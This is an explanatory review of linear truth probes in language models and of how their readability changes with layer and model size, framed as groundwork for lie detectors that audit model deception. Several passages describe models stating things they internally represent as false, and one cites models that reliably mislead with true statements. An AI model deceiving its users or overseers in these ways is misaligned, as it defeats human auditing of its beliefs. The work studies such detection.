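# How readable a language model's beliefs are at different layers and model sizes

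## What it means for a belief to be linearly readable

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, computing many intermediate numbers along the way. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes some of those numbers and guesses a property of the text, such as whether a statement in it is true. Since about 2022, researchers have used probes to estimate what a model believes, meaning what it represents as true, which may differ from the facts and from what the model writes. The quality of the estimate depends on the model and on which of its layers the probe reads, so the two questions are which layer gives the clearest reading and whether larger models are easier or harder to read than smaller ones.

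### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The list at one token and one layer is called an activation. OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model used in the early work on truth, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

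A layer's attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so "baseball" can rule out the animal sense of a later "bat". A second part then works on each token separately. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as reading the current activation, computing something from it, and adding the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so what an early layer contributes stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

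Information moves only forward through the text, so in "The earth is round", only the activation at "round" can draw on the entire sentence. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that if the model computes a judgement about a claim, the activation at the last token is the first that could contain it. Most truth probes therefore read the last token.

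### What a linear probe computes

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and compares the total with a cutoff. Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, and that four statements gave these values at some layer:

| Statement | Activation | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy. | (4, 3) | 1 |
| Tripoli is in Libya. | (2, 0) | 2 |
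| Rome is in Libya. | (3, 4) | −1 |
| Tripoli is in Italy. | (1, 2) | −1 |

Neither number separates the true statements from the false ones by itself. Ranking the statements by the first number, for example, gives true, false, true, false. But with weights of 1 and −1, both true statements score above zero and both false ones score below. On a graph, the line where the two numbers are equal separates the two groups. The weights (1, −1) give the truth direction, which is perpendicular to that line and points from the false side to the true side. With 4,096 numbers, the line becomes a flat surface in 4,096-dimensional space, but the arithmetic is the same.

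Many probes also convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + e^−score), so a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and −1 becomes 0.27. The weights usually come from logistic regression, which adjusts them until these values fit the labels. A cruder method is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Here it gives weights of (1, −1.5), which also separate the four statements if the cutoff is −1.

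A property counts as linearly readable only if a probe recovers it on examples it did not train on. Success on the training examples is weak evidence, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random.

### Scoring a probe

A probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of pairs, each made of one true and one false statement, in which the true statement gets the higher score. Suppose a probe gives three new true statements the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and three new false ones 0.5, −0.4 and −1.3. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.2 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect probe reaches 1.

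AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff. Adding 2 to all six scores doesn't change their ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.89, but accuracy with a cutoff of zero drops from five out of six to three out of six. AUROC therefore measures whether the signal is there, but it is a poor measure of whether an alarm with a particular cutoff would go off at the right time.

Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, so 0.11 here. Wu and Wei (2026) prefer it in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* because AUROC can't go above 1, which makes steady progress look like stagnation near the top. For example, if AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.975 across a series of models, probe error halves each time, from 0.20 to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025, even though the gains in AUROC shrink.

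### Information and format

Linear probes were first used on image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a probe to each of many layers in these networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at different spots. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into classes, a probe on the raw image misclassified 99% of test images. The error rate fell from almost every probe to the next, reaching 31% near the end of the network.

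It seems odd that the probes got better in deeper layers, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and no computation can add information about its input. This is the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. The deeper layers therefore could not have held more information about the photograph than the earlier ones.

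Alain and Bengio answered that the network changes the format of the information. They illustrated this with a picture of a lion beside the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contained more information, but only the picture would help a person recognize the danger and escape.

Activations can contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones even when a linear probe can't separate them. Suppose again that each activation consists of two numbers, with true statements at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two numbers is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, but no weighted sum can recover the label. The true points and the false points both average to (0, 0), so no straight line has one pair on each side. If the next layer computes the product and stores it as a third number, a linear probe works perfectly, although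 the layer has added no new information.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information an activation carries about a label is how much the best predictor's average surprise at the label (its expected negative log-probability) falls when the predictor can see the activation. Ordinary information is the special case where the family contains every possible predictor. The paper gives the example of an intercepted message in cipher, which formally contains the enemy's plans but is useless until somebody decrypts it. Like decryption, a layer of a network can create usable information.

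Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved, under a mild assumption, that the activations of the language model BERT hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. They concluded that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most powerful probe available, and that probing for any other purpose needs a proper notion of "ease of extraction". The same problem arises when probing for truth. A reader who knows geography can tell from the words "Tripoli is in Libya" whether the statement is true. A probe large enough to store geographic facts could do the same, and its success would be evidence about the facts stored in the probe. A linear probe is too small to store them, but the model stores facts in its weights, and its layers bring them in as they process the words. If a linear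 truth probe improves with depth, that is evidence that the network has combined the text with stored facts and represented the result in a simple form.

The argument holds for the activations at all tokens taken together. A single token's activation can gain information from layer to layer because attention brings it over from earlier tokens, and a last-token probe may improve for that reason too. A failed linear probe also doesn't show that the model lacks the property, since the property may be stored in the multiply-the-numbers format.

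### The first truth probes

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what models know without using human labels. They gave each model every yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and searched for a direction in activation space that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to about 1, with neither near one half. Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 67% for the models' own answers and 84% for a probe trained with labels. These averages exclude one of the six models, which had trained on much of the test material. The more suggestive result came from one model, UnifiedQA. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80% to 71%, but the unsupervised method's accuracy did not fall.

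In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote about 6,000 sentences on six topics, each labeled true or false. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the result shows what a small network can read, which is a weaker claim than linear readability. Li and colleagues used linear probes, one for each attention head (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) of LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe for the best head reached 83% accuracy.

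Levinstein and Herrmann then tried both earlier methods on LLaMA-30B. The label-free method scored between 50% and 57% on plain statements paired with their negations, mostly because it had learned which sentence contained the negation. Classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's, reading the last layer, scored 83% on scientific facts but only 41% on negated versions of such facts, which is below chance. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised the score on negated facts only to 53%.

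### Truth, belief, statement and reading

These experiments involve four things that are easy to confuse: whether a sentence is true, what the model believes about it, how the model answers when asked about it, and what number a probe outputs. For example, one sentence in Azaria and Mitchell's data states that humans have five senses. Strictly speaking, this is probably false, since humans also have balance and a sense of where their limbs are. A model trained on schoolbooks may well represent it as true anyway. The model's answer can vary with who is asking and how, and somebody has to interpret the probe's number.

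A model can state something it doesn't believe without intending to deceive. Azaria and Mitchell note that models write one token at a time and can't go back. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", it is very hard to finish the sentence correctly, and the model may be able to detect the falsehood only after the sentence is complete. Li and colleagues found that a probe on LLaMA-7B classified answers correctly 40 percentage points more often than the model produced truthful ones, which they describe as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". Some of that gap surely comes from the difference in tasks, because a probe that guesses gets half of its two-way choices right, while a model writing freely has no such baseline. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, also question some researchers' inference that a model lies whenever its probe and its output disagree.

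Inferring a belief from a successful probe is the hardest step. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that a probe learns to predict its training labels. If every true sentence in the training set is also commonly believed, or easy to check online, the probe may have found a representation of that property rather than of truth. They compare this to someone who forecasts share prices well using only the tips of a reliably wrong uncle, by reversing them. The forecasts are based entirely on the uncle's tips, yet they are the opposite of what he thinks.

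*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on a forecasting model's activations gave substantially better calibrated probabilities than the model stated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. The model may have had a better internal estimate than the one it stated, but a probe trained on outcomes could also have learned to correct the model's overconfidence.

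Levinstein and Herrmann, borrowing from earlier work on representation, hold that calling a pattern found by a probe a "belief" requires that the model also use it. Mendozza and Søgaard tested linear probes against four criteria: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity across subjects. Their *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that large models do well on accuracy, and that pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changes what the models do. Coherence was only moderate. These results are decent support for belief in the thin sense, at least in large models, and the evidence on use is the hardest to explain as a lucky correlation.

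### Why the layer and the size matter for honesty

A lie is commonly defined as a false statement by someone who believes it to be false, so catching a model lying requires some access to its beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may not be lying, because it might have come to believe the claim or learned it as a reflex. They distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors could be one imperfect tool among several in an audit, from a strong hope, that detectors could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They judge the strong hope to be well out of reach of current methods and the weak one still plausible. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a model can mislead with statements that aren't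 false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested for this and found that some models do it reliably.

The choice of layer matters because a probe at a badly chosen layer can miss a belief that is readable a few layers away, and an auditor couldn't distinguish this from a model that lacks the belief. Size matters because developers keep releasing larger models, and each one needs its own probe. Wu and Wei point out that safety teams can't currently know how good that probe will be until they have collected labels and trained it. Most research also uses models small enough to run cheaply. If readability falls as models grow, those results overstate how well probes work on larger models, and probes will be least reliable on the models that could do the most damage by lying.

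## Building a measurement that can be compared across layers and sizes

The AUROC of a truth probe depends on the labels, the examples, the token the probe reads and the method used to fit it. The scale of the plot also affects how a trend in AUROC looks. Comparisons across layers or models have to keep these choices the same, and even then some choices favor a particular layer or size.

### Labels: true, or known to the model

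The simplest label records whether a statement is true. Wu and Wei took their labels from Wikidata5M, a public collection of facts about people, places and things. They sampled subjects across ten levels of fame so that the set wouldn't be mostly well-known names. Many of the facts are therefore obscure, and a small model may never have learned them.

Probe error can be lower for a larger model simply because it knows more. Suppose a small model knows 60% of the facts in a test and a large one knows 90%. Both represent what they know so clearly that a probe gives every known truth a high score and every known falsehood a low one. Statements the model knows nothing about get scores in between, in random order. The probe can then score a false statement above a true one only if the model knows neither, and it does so for half of those pairs. Probe error is 0.4 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.08 for the small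 model and 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005 for the large one. The small model's error is sixteen times higher, although the beliefs of both models are perfectly readable.

One remedy is to keep only the facts that each model answers correctly. Both errors in the example then drop to zero, as they should if the goal is to measure how clearly a model represents what it knows. But each model is then tested on a different set of facts. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) had models play a bluffing game and kept only the facts that a model knew and chose to lie about. That left 24 of 35 facts for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 of 35 for Phi-3-mini. ("7B" means that the model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) A filter like this usually keeps more of the obscure facts for larger models, so their test may also be harder.

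A compromise is to test every model on facts the smallest one knows. Wu and Wei did this for a second dataset, in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct about both statements in each pair and kept the pair only if the model accepted the true one and rejected the false one. About one pair in eight passed, whereas random guessing would have passed one in four, so passing is weak evidence of knowledge. One surviving pair asks whether A. Boovaraghamoorthy belongs to the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam or to the National Socialist German Workers' Party, which a reader can guess from the name.

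Filtering claims by whether the model answers them correctly also fails if the model answers badly. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J, an early open model, on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, while a linear probe was right 71.0% of the time. A filter based on GPT-J's answers would have kept a nearly random half of the claims. Liu and colleagues also found that in most disagreements between probe and answer, one of the two was uncertain, so "known" is a matter of degree and any filter has to set a threshold. For lie detection, the filter also removes the most interesting cases, in which a model represents the truth but gives a different answer.

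A probe's accuracy on plain truth labels depends on both what the model knows and how readable that knowledge is. Its accuracy on filtered labels comes closer to measuring readability alone. A comparison across model sizes is easiest to interpret if it reports both results, along with each model's own accuracy.

### Examples that don't give the answer away

Wu and Wei's truth data consists of minimal pairs, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" (true) and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" (false). The two statements share everything except the answer, so the probe can't use the subject, the topic or the sentence structure to tell them apart. "Marine Corps" appears in true statements too, because each false answer is the true answer for somebody else. The test set also contains kinds of fact, such as marriages, that the training set lacks.

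Even so, the wording of some statements can reveal whether they are true. In one pair, one statement gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as Gen'ichi and the other gives it as Angelo, so the spelling is enough to identify the true one. A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on facts about given names.

A probe might also detect how plausible a statement is instead of whether it is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between the truth of their statements and the probability a large model gave to the text. It was 0.85 for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" but −0.63 for negated statements, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. They also trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word.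 Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be improbable, so the truth probes must have detected something besides plausibility.

If the examples are too easy, a probe succeeds at every layer, so its scores don't show how readability changes with depth. Nyoma trained probes to separate lies from honest answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and got an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. All the lies came from prompts that opened with the same role-play instructions, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma suspected that the probes had learned to recognize the template, which is possible at any layer, including the first.

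Many public datasets have this problem. Wu and Wei tested 14 public datasets on safety with a classifier based only on which words and word pairs a text contains, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all of them. On half of these datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with 32 labeled examples, which leaves little room for a better layer or a larger model to score higher.

Matching the structure of paired sentences doesn't stop a probe from detecting a concept from the words alone. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) paired sentences of similar structure, one expressing a concept such as ambition and the other not, but the words could differ. For example, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" was paired with "I need the followers to see this". In Llama-3-8B, a probe reached 87% accuracy on the average of the token embeddings, which are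 the activations before the first layer, so the model's 32 layers could add at most 13 points.

The best protection is to measure how well the answer can be predicted from the text alone, then report how much better the probe does. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about spelling. In one task, the model had to count how often a letter occurs in a word. Guessing from the word's length was right 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. Length helps because a word needs to be fairly long to contain the same letter three times.

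### The token the probe reads

"The last token" can mean several things. Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop that ends the statement. When they read them at the final word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by word, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true. Wu and Wei present each statement as a user's message and read the activations at the last token of the chat formatting that follows it. This token is the same for every statement, which removes the problem.

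Probing every model at the same token can still favor some models over others. Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a true statement into a false one, token by token, to see which ones affected the model's true-or-false answer. In LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, the full stop carried information about the whole statement. In the 70B model, it did so for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. A probe that reads only the full stop could therefore underestimate how readable the largest model's beliefs are on some topics.

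Wu and Wei compared probes that read only the last token with probes that read a weighted combination of the last 64 tokens, with weights that were also learned. With 100 labels, the last token worked better. With 10,000 labels, the combination lowered probe error by 0.046 in a 1.5B model, 0.040 in a 7B model and 0.025 in a 32B model. Reading only the last token therefore raises error more in smaller models, which makes the improvement with size look bigger than it does with the combination.

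The choice of token affects the curve across layers just as much. In Abdelwahab and colleagues' data, a probe on the last token's embedding was close to chance, since a single word out of context carries little information about ambition, while a probe on the averaged embeddings started at 87%. The last-token curve therefore climbs steeply and the averaged curve is fairly flat, although both come from the same model and the same sentences.

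### Two ways to find the direction

The main alternative to logistic regression is the difference of means. With μ₊ for the average activation of the true statements and μ₋ for that of the false ones, its direction is

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Marks and Tegmark also give a version with a correction:

θ_c = Σ⁻¹θ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, computed after subtracting from each activation the average for statements with the same label. It measures how much each component of the activation varies among those statements, and which components vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ lets the probe cancel variation unrelated to truth.

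Here is a small case in which the two directions differ. Suppose the first number in an activation depends on whether the statement is true, on whether its subject is famous, and on noise. The second number depends only on fame. If t, s and n stand for truth, fame and noise, each either 1 or −1, the activation is (2t + 2s + n, s). This gives eight statements:

| Statements | Activations | First number | First minus twice second |
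|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous subject | (5, 1), (3, 1) | 5, 3 | 3, 1 |
| True, obscure subject | (1, −1), (−1, −1) | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| False, famous subject | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | 1, −1 | −1, −3 |
| False, obscure subject | (−3, −1), (−5, −1) | −3, −5 | −1, −3 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so θ = (4, 0) and the probe ignores the second number. With a cutoff of zero, it gets six of the eight right, misclassifying one true statement about an obscure subject and one false statement about a famous one.

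Within each group, the first number has variance 5, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 2. So Σ has rows (5, 2) and (2, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 5), and θ_c = (4, −8). Up to scale, this is the first number minus twice the second, which removes fame entirely and classifies all eight correctly. The two directions are 63 degrees apart.

Logistic regression gives the same direction as the corrected version here. When a straight line can separate the groups, logistic regression moves toward the line with the widest gap on either side, and for these eight points that line also gives weights proportional to (1, −2). Marks and Tegmark proved more generally that if both groups follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, θ_c and logistic regression give the same direction with unlimited data.

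Either θ or θ_c could be called the truth direction, depending on the purpose. In the example, turning a false statement into a true one adds exactly (4, 0) to the activation, so θ describes how the model represents truth. θ_c is the best direction for reading truth from the activation when fame interferes.

Marks and Tegmark checked this on real models by adding each direction to the activations while the model classified false statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant that the model labeled false statements "true" as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, directions learned from statements about cities scored 0.77 when found by difference of means and 0.13 when found by logistic regression. In the 70B model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the choice of method mattered much less.

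The choice of probe can also bias a comparison between model sizes. In LLaMA-2-7B, the difference of means classified new kinds of statements less accurately than logistic regression did, but in the two larger models they were about equal. A study using only the difference of means would therefore have found a larger benefit from size than one using only logistic regression.

The difference of means has a practical advantage when there are few examples, because it doesn't require estimating Σ. For activations of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which a few hundred statements can't determine. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B responds to mildly awkward requests, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. The model answered some requests and responded to others with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 requests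 in half and used each half to estimate the direction separating the two kinds of response. The two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82 for the difference of means, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and 0.29 for a regression with a penalty on large weights. Both methods sorted new requests about equally well, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe has found a stable direction.

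### The scale

Each halving of probe error looks smaller than the last on a plot of AUROC, but a logarithmic plot of probe error shows them all as the same size. On Wu and Wei's truth data, AUROC seems to plateau as it approaches 1 in larger models, while log probe error keeps falling in a nearly straight line.

A ceiling on accuracy can also create a trend with model size. Acharya and colleagues measured the gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. In one task the gap shrank as models got larger, with a correlation of −0.81. But in the largest models the probe's accuracy was already 0.99 to 1.00, so the gap had to shrink as the model's answers improved. When they repeated the analysis with log(p / (1 − p)) in place of each accuracy p, which stretches the scale near 1, the correlation weakened to −0.31, which is compatible with chance.

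The log scale also magnifies mistakes in the labels. If 1% of the labels in each group are wrong, even a perfect probe has an error of about 0.01, so a curve that flattens near that value may reflect label errors rather than a limit of the models.

### Errors that look like trends

Many papers report the score of each model's best layer, which favors deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. Suppose every layer of two models has a true accuracy of 80% and the test has 100 statements. Chance would typically shift each measured accuracy by about 4 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of 24 layers (the number in the smallest Qwen2.5 model) would score about 88% on average, and the best of 80 (the number in the largest) about 90%. The actual bias is smaller because neighboring layers' errors overlap. It also shrinks as the test grows, and should be negligible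 with the 36,000 test examples that Wu and Wei used.

Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another avoids inflating its accuracy. Acharya and colleagues split their words into three parts and chose the layer for each part using the other two. Taking the best layer without this split gave accuracies that were 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, and the difference was no larger in deeper models. However, they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so the deeper models had no extra layers to choose from. The selection also wasn't completely separate from the test words, because the probes whose scores picked the layer had trained partly on those words. The result is a reasonable estimate of how much choosing among 12 layers inflates accuracy, but it doesn't show that the effect would stay small when choosing among 80.

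Using the same relative depths in every model, as Wu and Wei did within each model family, gives every size the same number of chances to score well. They also compared three pairs of models that differ in size but not in depth, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, which both have 28 layers. Across six tasks, the last-token probe did better on the larger model in all 18 comparisons, which extra layers can't explain.

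Larger models are also wider, so their probes have more weights. A last-token probe has 896 weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 8,192 on the 72B model. Extra weights can help a probe fit a complicated pattern if it has many labels, but they encourage overfitting if it has few. Abdelwahab and colleagues therefore compressed every activation to the same length. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and kept the top 20, 40 or 80. In layer 15, probes with 80 weights detected ambition with 80% accuracy in Llama-3-8B, 83% in Gemma-2-2B and 82% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 91%, 91% and 89% at full width. Llama, the largest model, was two points ahead of Qwen, the smallest, at full width but two points behind at equal width. This suggests that the larger model's advantage may come from its probe's extra weights. However, compression might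 discard the direction the probe needs, and it may discard more information from one model than from another.

Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which changed AUROC by −0.001 on average across 13 models, with a spread of about 0.01. Because the added flexibility didn't help, the probes' extra weights are less likely to explain the better results in larger models. They remain a possible explanation, because a wider activation also gives a linear probe more inputs.

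The last error is mistaking a probe that reads the prompt for one that reads the model's state. A common safeguard, the random-label control, is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If the probe still scores well, the procedure must have a flaw, such as test examples that leaked into training. Jalal-Kamali ran this control 200 times per layer, and from layer 16 onward the probe trained on the real labels outscored all 200 shuffled-label probes. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels in one test and fed the model random tokens in another, and accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer in both.

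These controls are worth running, but they can't detect wording that gives away the label. If every lie begins with the same role-play instructions, shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the instructions and the label. The shuffled probe then fails and the real one succeeds, so the real one passes the control, as Nyoma's probe probably would have.

Jalal-Kamali's other control addresses this. The probe on Llama-3.3-70B predicted whether the model was about to ask a clarifying question with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which read the same prompts but did not generate the responses. This second probe reached 0.72, because some requests were more ambiguous than others and any competent model represents that. Only the remaining 14 points or so can be specific to the 70B model's decision, and part of that difference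 may come from the 70B model representing the prompt better.

The small-model baseline works well for a question about one model's behavior, because the small model has no access to the answer. For questions about truth, a classifier that sees only the text is the better baseline, because the small model has also learned some of the facts.

### Judging a published curve

- Look up how well a text-only classifier does. If it comes close to the probe, the curve says little about the model.
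- Check the earliest layers. A last-token truth probe that already does well there is probably reading something simpler than truth.
- Find out whether every model faced the same statements, and how many of them the smallest model knows.
- Make sure that the token, the type of probe and the number of labels stay the same across sizes.
- See how the authors chose the layer, how many they tried per model, and whether the scoring data played a part in the choice.
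- If the curve flattens above an AUROC of about 0.95, replot it as log probe error and consider how many labels might be wrong.
- Compare the differences between layers or models with the variation between repeated runs. A peak that is 0.01 higher than its neighbors means little if repeated runs differ by 0.02.

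## How a network comes to separate true statements from false ones

A last-token truth probe should fail in the earliest layers, because the model hasn't yet recalled the fact it needs. To tell that "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, a model has to recall where Chicago is, compare that with "Canada", and represent the result in a form that a weighted sum can read. Researchers have studied recall in detail since 2022. They understand the comparison less well, and the clearest account of it comes from a study of a tiny model trained on artificial data.

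### Recalling a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They first ran the model normally. Then they added random noise to the subject's tokens before the first layer, which made the right answer less likely. They repeated the noisy run but replaced one activation with its value from the normal run. If this makes the right answer likely again, that activation carries much of the information required to produce it.

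Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the part of each layer that works on each token separately) mattered much more than attention at that token, while attention mattered more at the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recognize a subject and add information stored about it, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the sentence's last token.

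*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that cut connections between tokens instead of restoring activations. When the last token could not draw on the subject in a few neighboring middle or upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. When it could not draw on the other words, which specify the property wanted, the probability fell by 35% to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about which property is wanted before it receives the answer.

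Researchers also converted a model's activations into words by applying its final output step to earlier layers. At the last token of "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words at a subject's last token appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. Switching off early MLPs lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

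The model collects many attributes at the subject, and attention then selects one. Attention supplied the answer in 68% of queries. In those queries, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th among the words at the subject's token.

### What later work revised

Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, finds activations that recall of a fact depends on, but it doesn't necessarily show where the model stores the fact. Hase and colleagues (2023), cited by Geva and colleagues, changed facts by editing weights in places other than those such methods identified.

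The roles of attention and MLPs in recalling facts may also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced recall in 17 models. GPT and Llama models fit the earlier account, but in Qwen models early attention at the subject mattered more than the MLPs.

Qwen may not store facts in its attention, despite this result. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also found a strong effect of early attention, in GPT-J, and attributed it to the model assembling a name from several tokens. When the researchers held attention in its noisy state, restoring activations still had most of its effect, so attention didn't seem to be passing on the facts. Choe and colleagues saw much the same in Qwen, but they thought the method was at fault and switched attention off completely. That damaged recall more than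 switching off the MLPs did. However, a model that can't assemble "Space Needle" can't recall anything about it, wherever the fact is stored, so it still seems unclear where Qwen stores facts.

More important for probing, a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two copies of a small model the capitals of invented countries, using only sentences like "The capital of X is Y." They had earlier trained one copy on other capitals in five formats, such as questions and dialogues, and the other on statements alone. Both copies completed the training sentence almost perfectly. When given "- Capital of X:", the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second never was.

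When Jang and colleagues replaced the activation just before the answer with the one from the ordinary sentence, the second copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the activation at the country's name had no effect, so the problem was at the end of the prompt. They didn't train truth probes, but a last-token probe might similarly miss a stored fact if the statement's wording doesn't trigger retrieval.

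### Chicago in Canada, layer by layer

For "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the process probably runs like this:

1. Before the first layer, the activation at "Canada" contains nothing about Chicago. A probe could learn only that some countries appear in true statements more often than others.
2. In the early and middle layers, attention brings "city" to "Chicago", which rules out the band and the musical. The MLPs add attributes such as Illinois, Lake Michigan and the United States.
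3. At "in", the model gathers the request for a location, and later attention fetches "United States" as a likely continuation. The model predicts a next word at every token, so it does this even though the text continues with "Canada".
4. At "Canada", attention looks back at the earlier tokens. The recalled country and the stated country are now in the same activation.
5. The model compares them, and attention can carry the result on to the full stop, where Marks and Tegmark read it.

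The tracing experiments support the first three steps. They studied models completing sentences, so the last two steps are an inference.

Step 4 isn't enough for a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones. Suppose the activation is the sum of a part that depends on the city and a part that depends on the country. Two true statements pair Chicago with the United States and Toronto with Canada, and two false ones swap the countries. The true statements together contain each city and each country once, and so do the false ones, so the two groups have the same average activation. No flat surface can separate them, just as in the earlier example where the label depended on the product of two numbers. The model therefore has to do something nonlinear in step 5.

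### Why predicting text rewards tracking truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* why a network trained only to predict the next word might learn to separate true statements from false ones. Their explanation is that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false near false. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

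They built an artificial world with this property. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "Chicago, United States, Toronto, Canada". A hidden variable decides whether the example is true. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Style and vocabulary don't indicate whether an example is true, so the model can detect a false one only by checking the first attribute against what it has memorized.

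The benefit of checking is easy to calculate. Let A be the number of possible attributes, and suppose that A is large and the model has memorized every fact. A model that ignores the first statement should give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ over all the attributes. Its loss (the negative log-probability of what actually comes next) is log(1/ρ) on true examples and log(A/(1 − ρ)) on false ones. A model that checks has a loss of 0 on true examples and log A on false ones. The average saving is

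ρ log(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log(1/(1 − ρ))

With base-2 logarithms, this is 1 bit per example when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99 and 0.01 bits when ρ is 0.999. A model therefore gains less from detecting falsehoods when they are rarer.

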